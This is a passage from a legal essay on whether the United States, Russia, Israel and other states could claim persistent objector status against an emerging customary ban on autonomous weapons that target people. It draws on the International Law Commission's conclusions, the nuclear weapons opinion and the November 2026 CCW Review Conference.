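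Israel asked the Commission to change "substantial" to "sufficient", but the Commission kept "substantial". The choice could matter for autonomous weapons, because "substantial" suggests a large number of states, whereas a "sufficient" number might be quite small if it included the right ones.

For a government that wants to keep a weapon, blocking a customary rule is easier and more valuable than claiming an exemption as a persistent objector. Whoever asserts a customary rule has to prove that it exists, so the government does not have to show that its own objections were clear, persistent and consistent. A successful block also leaves its allies and suppliers free to use the weapon, whereas an exemption covers only the objector. Its lawyers would therefore argue first that no rule exists, and rely on the exemption only if that failed.

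The nuclear weapons opinion shows how opposition can block a rule. The General Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in a series of resolutions, the first of which passed in 1961 by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The Court said that resolutions can provide evidence of opinio juris, depending on their content and the conditions in which states adopt them. But several of the resolutions on nuclear weapons had passed with "substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions". The Court found that the resolutions were a clear sign of deep concern but did not establish a belief among states that using the weapons was illegal.

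The resolutions on autonomous weapons have the opposite weakness. Only 13 of the 177 states that took part in the 2025 vote opposed the text or abstained, which on numbers alone looks like too few to matter. But the resolutions do not declare autonomous attacks on people illegal. If the Assembly one day did so and the vote split the same way, the opponents could no longer rely on their numbers to prevent a customary rule from forming.

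Opponents of a rule that most states support would have to argue that their votes weigh more than others. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the International Court of Justice said that the practice behind a new rule should include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". The United States relied on this in the nuclear weapons proceedings, arguing that custom could not form over the objection of the states that possessed the weapons. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument would favour the countries that build and use them. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the 2025 resolution, and China and Türkiye abstained. A rule that all five rejected would lack much of the relevant practice.

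This argument has some support beyond the governments that benefit from it. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law counted the states that had been developing blinding lasers as specially affected by the question of whether they were legal. It would also be strange to describe general practice on a weapon without including most of the armed forces that have it.

But the people a weapon may kill, and their states, have at least as much at stake as its owners. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented from the nuclear weapons opinion, thought that the consequences of using a weapon, rather than ownership of it, should decide who is specially affected. The Commission also interprets the term broadly, saying in its commentary that a rule on foreign investment requires the practice of the countries receiving the money as well as those sending it, and that the term does not refer to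 "the relative power of States". On this approach, Libya and Lebanon are specially affected by autonomous weapons, and Ukraine is affected both as a user and as a target.

The reply is persuasive, but it only adds states to the group. The United States and Russia would remain in it, and a court would still have to explain how a practice could be general when the main users of a weapon had rejected the rule. Giving those users a veto would go too far, because the states with most to lose from a restriction could then decide whether anyone was bound by it. Their opposition should count heavily against a ban on targeting people while little contrary practice exists, but it would count for less if some of them began to accept limits on their own weapons as a matter of law.

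## Whether the United States, Russia and other objectors would qualify

No new customary rule on autonomous weapons has formed, but what governments say now could determine which states are exempt if one does. Opponents of restrictions have said a great deal, but mostly about a possible treaty, and it is unclear how much of it would count as objection to a customary rule.

### What the objectors have said

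American opposition to a ban goes back at least to 2017. The United States' 2020 statement to the expert group in Geneva, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, lists a November 2017 briefing paper on why the delegation did not support a ban.

The United States set out its legal position most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It said that IHL already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations, and that IHL "does not prohibit the use of autonomy in weapon systems". As evidence it cited state practice, saying that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets "without legal controversy". Its examples were the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. It also argued that new bans could lead to more civilian deaths by favouring older, less precise weapons.

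The same submission rejects "meaningful human control" as a standard. It argues that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment, and that automation can sometimes carry out a person's intentions better than manual control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" in the Geneva draft and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

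The United States took the same position in a working paper of 4 November 2026. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports the US argument that nobody has demonstrated a need for new bans, or proved that these weapons by their very nature strike indiscriminately or cause excessive injury. In the paper, the United States also proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument.

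Human Rights Watch (2021) listed Russia, India and the United States among the most notable states that considered existing IHL sufficient and opposed negotiating a new instrument. In working papers for the Geneva group, Russia has accepted that people should control these weapons but has insisted that each state should decide how. It has also repeatedly voted against the General Assembly's resolutions.

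Israel also opposes binding rules. India has softened since 2023, when it voted against the first General Assembly resolution in committee.

China is harder to classify as an objector. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armed forces would want. O'Connell writes in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that China, Russia and the United States have made common cause to prevent a ban. They may share that interest, but China's public statements would give it the weakest claim of the three to persistent objector status.

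### The conference of November 2026

States disagreed over these positions at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block the proposal.

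Russia began by blocking the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Farge reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), published in the newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, gives the most detailed account of the drafting. On Thursday evening the text still included "negotiate", but in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative. During Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol", which in the CCW means a binding annex, and then any presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".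 Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were out of the text by half past three.

The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", but AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) does not report that he named those countries.

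Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, writing that they weakened the text all week and got what they wanted. But he describes only Russian refusals in the final hours, and Farge also attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. The United States opposed binding rules from the start and pressed for a slower, non-binding process. It did not get the five years it had asked for, but it can still veto whatever the talks produce.

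The word "elaborate" already appeared in the expert group's 2021 mandate, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The treaty's supporters therefore gained something in 2026, because the task is now to produce the instrument itself, but they did not get a commitment that it would be binding.

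A government worried about customary law might have reason to oppose the word "negotiate". O'Connell argues in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that negotiation alone could do much to create a customary ban, even without a finished treaty. There is no evidence that this was Russia's reason. Løvold reports that the head of its delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Avoiding the word would offer limited protection anyway, since governments can declare what they believe the law to be whatever the talks are called.

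### Opposing a treaty and rejecting a rule

A government can oppose a treaty without objecting to a customary rule with the same content, for example because it dislikes the forum or thinks the text premature. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating. He was objecting to the timing and did not reject a rule. Russia's stand in November 2026 has the same weakness to the extent that it concerned observers and the choice of verbs.

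The argument that existing law suffices comes closer to qualifying, because it implies that no further prohibition is needed. But it is ambiguous, because a government could hold that existing law is enough and later accept a new customary rule as a clarification of it.

The United States removed some of this ambiguity in its 2024 submission by stating what existing law allows. If the law permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, it cannot also contain a general ban on them. The International Law Commission accepts objections meant to defeat a rule for everyone, so the United States did not have to ask for an exemption for itself.

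Nuclear-armed states have objected much more explicitly to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. When it was adopted in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join it and would not accept any claim that it reflected customary law or contributed to the development of customary law. In October 2018 Russia and China joined them in a statement that also rejected any effect on customary law. Both statements came before the treaty entered into force in 2021.

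The American submission on autonomous weapons does not discuss whether a new customary rule could form. An opponent would contrast this with the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which Washington and Moscow both explicitly refused to accept as customary law. They could reply that the treaty was finished when they rejected it, whereas on autonomous weapons there are only proposals. That reply is fair for now, but it will weaken as the proposals become more exact.

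### A ban on targeting people in 2035

Suppose that a customary ban on autonomous weapons that target people crystallises in 2035. Most states have declared their use illegal and refrain from it for that reason. Suppose also that the United States and Russia have kept speaking and voting as they did up to 2026, and that the ban has not become peremptory.

| Condition | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
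| Open objection | Clear on autonomy in general, less clear on people as targets | Public, but partly about procedure |
| Persistence | Probably met, with papers and statements since 2017 | Probably met, with a position on record by 2021 and repeated votes |
| Consistency | Arguable, because of its consensus texts and domestic policy | Arguable, because of its consensus texts and its acceptance of human control |
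| Objection before the rule forms | Met for a general ban, doubtful for this narrower one | The same |
| Objection after the rule forms | Depends on what it says after 2035 | The same |

The main difficulty for the United States is the scope of its objection. Its examples of accepted practice are mostly air defences, which have little bearing on attacks on soldiers.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, shows why autonomy in general and attacks on people raise separate legal questions. Crootof reasons that autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful as a class, because armed forces already use them lawfully. A better argument against some of them, which Crootof also identifies, is that a machine may be unable to tell an active fighter from a wounded one. That argument applies only to weapons that target people.

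An objector could reply with another of Crootof's examples, the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has reportedly installed along the demilitarised zone with North Korea. It identifies people and fires after consulting a human supervisor, but also has a fully autonomous mode. Crootof thinks even that mode might be lawful in areas where everyone present can be presumed to be a combatant or to be taking part in the fighting. So there is a serious legal case for allowing some autonomous attacks on people, and a state that wants to rely on it in 2035 should be making it now.

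The narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, is already specific enough for states to object to it explicitly. Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted 12 submissions to the Secretary-General that mentioned the need for such a ban, and Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has since called for one too. If a state keeps responding with only general remarks about autonomy, others can argue that it never objected to this rule.

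### Possible contradictions

In 2019 the CCW states, including the United States and Russia, adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the United States helped to draft them, and they affirm that IHL applies in full and that human responsibility for compliance cannot pass to machines. But the principles do not forbid autonomous attacks on people, and a commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the person it kills. Joining the consensus would therefore not defeat an objection to the 2035 ban.

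They are more awkward for a state that objects to a duty of human control. The expert group's 2023 report, which the United States quotes in its own submission, says that "control with regard to weapon systems" is needed to uphold compliance with IHL. The United States answers that software and autonomous functions can provide this control. That reading is possible, but an opponent could argue that the United States accepted the principle and disputes only how to apply it. Russia has gone further by accepting human control in its own papers, so it could object to a particular standard but hardly to human control itself.

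The expert group also adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). A state could join that consensus without accepting a new rule. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, records agreement only on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The American draft articles help the objection more than they harm it. The United States proposed them in 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain. They forbid weapons designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders would not be responsible. Otherwise they let combatants rely on autonomous functions to identify, select and engage targets if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. The submission's account of the articles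 includes no exception for human targets, so they support the view that autonomous attacks on people can be lawful.

An opponent would find more evidence in Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2012 version excused some supervised defensive weapons from this review, but not if they selected people as targets. An opponent would say that the Pentagon itself treats targeting people as a special case.

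Extra scrutiny is not a legal prohibition. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, quote Pentagon talking points that listed no plans for lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised systems for local defence, but they expected that to change. The Inter-American Commission used American legislation against the United States in *Domingues*, so the Pentagon's directive could be used against it too. But a directive that the department can rewrite is weaker evidence of a legal belief than an act of Congress.

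Changes in voting matter least. The United States did not oppose the 2024 resolution but voted against the 2025 one. Perrin notes that the 2024 text mentioned a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The American draft articles use the same structure to sort weapons under existing law, so the United States did not concede a new ban by letting the phrase pass. India's shift is a bigger problem, because India went from opposing a resolution to accepting one and would need a new statement to show that it still objects.

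### How strong each claim would be

The United States has the best-documented claim to persistent objector status. Since at least 2017 it has told other governments that it does not support a ban, and it has given them written legal reasons to which they can respond. It would probably qualify as an objector to a customary ban on autonomy in general, or to a fixed standard of human control. It is uncertain whether it would qualify as an objector to a ban on targeting people, because its general statements barely address such a rule and its evidence comes mostly from missile defence.

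Russia's voting record is more consistent, and in Geneva in November 2026 it refused wording that almost everyone else seemed ready to accept. It clearly did not want new prohibitions. But a court would want to know which rule Russia rejects, and a refusal to negotiate does not show that. Russia's claim against the 2035 ban would therefore be weaker than the American one, unless Russia also stated that the law permits autonomous attacks on combatants.

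Either government could easily repair its position by declaring that it does not accept any emerging customary rule against autonomous attacks on lawful human targets, and by repeating this as the talks continue. Israel could do the same, and it too should repeat its objection, since the Commission did not adopt its view that one clear objection generally suffices. All three governments may be reluctant because explicitly rejecting an emerging rule can look like an admission that one is emerging. The nuclear-armed states avoided this problem by denying that any custom was developing.

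### What an exemption would change

An exempt state would still have to obey the rest of IHL, so the exemption would matter only for attacks that were lawful in every respect except that a machine had selected a person as the target.

Few courts would hear such a case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and Russia has never accepted it generally, so a claimant would need the consent of the state it was suing or a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. National courts might have to decide first whether the exemption applies, perhaps in the trial of a captured operator. The exemption belongs to the state, and it is unsettled whether an individual could rely on it. Governments would mostly argue about the exemption in diplomatic notes and in legal reviews of new weapons.

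American allies would not share the exemption, so Britain and South Korea would each need their own objection, though having co-sponsored the draft articles would help. An ally bound by the ban could not use the weapon, but it might be able to support American forces that did. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another only if the other state's act is wrongful, and an exempt state's use of the weapon would not be. Allies might still refuse, because a customary ban would lack a clause like the one in the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which lets members fight alongside states outside the treaty.

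The reverse problem arises when an exempt manufacturer's government allows exports to a country bound by the ban, because the buyer would break the law by using the weapon. The exporting state would probably not be responsible under the 2001 articles, which also require that the act would have been unlawful for the assisting state. But it would lose customers. Crootof records sales of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. This ban would not cover the Harpy, but a similar weapon built to attack people would have far fewer lawful buyers.

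An objector might also lose the ban's protection. If other states cannot invoke the rule against the United States, it is doubtful that the United States could invoke it against them, though Conclusion 15 does not settle the point. American soldiers could then face the banned weapons, and their government could not invoke the customary rule against their use.
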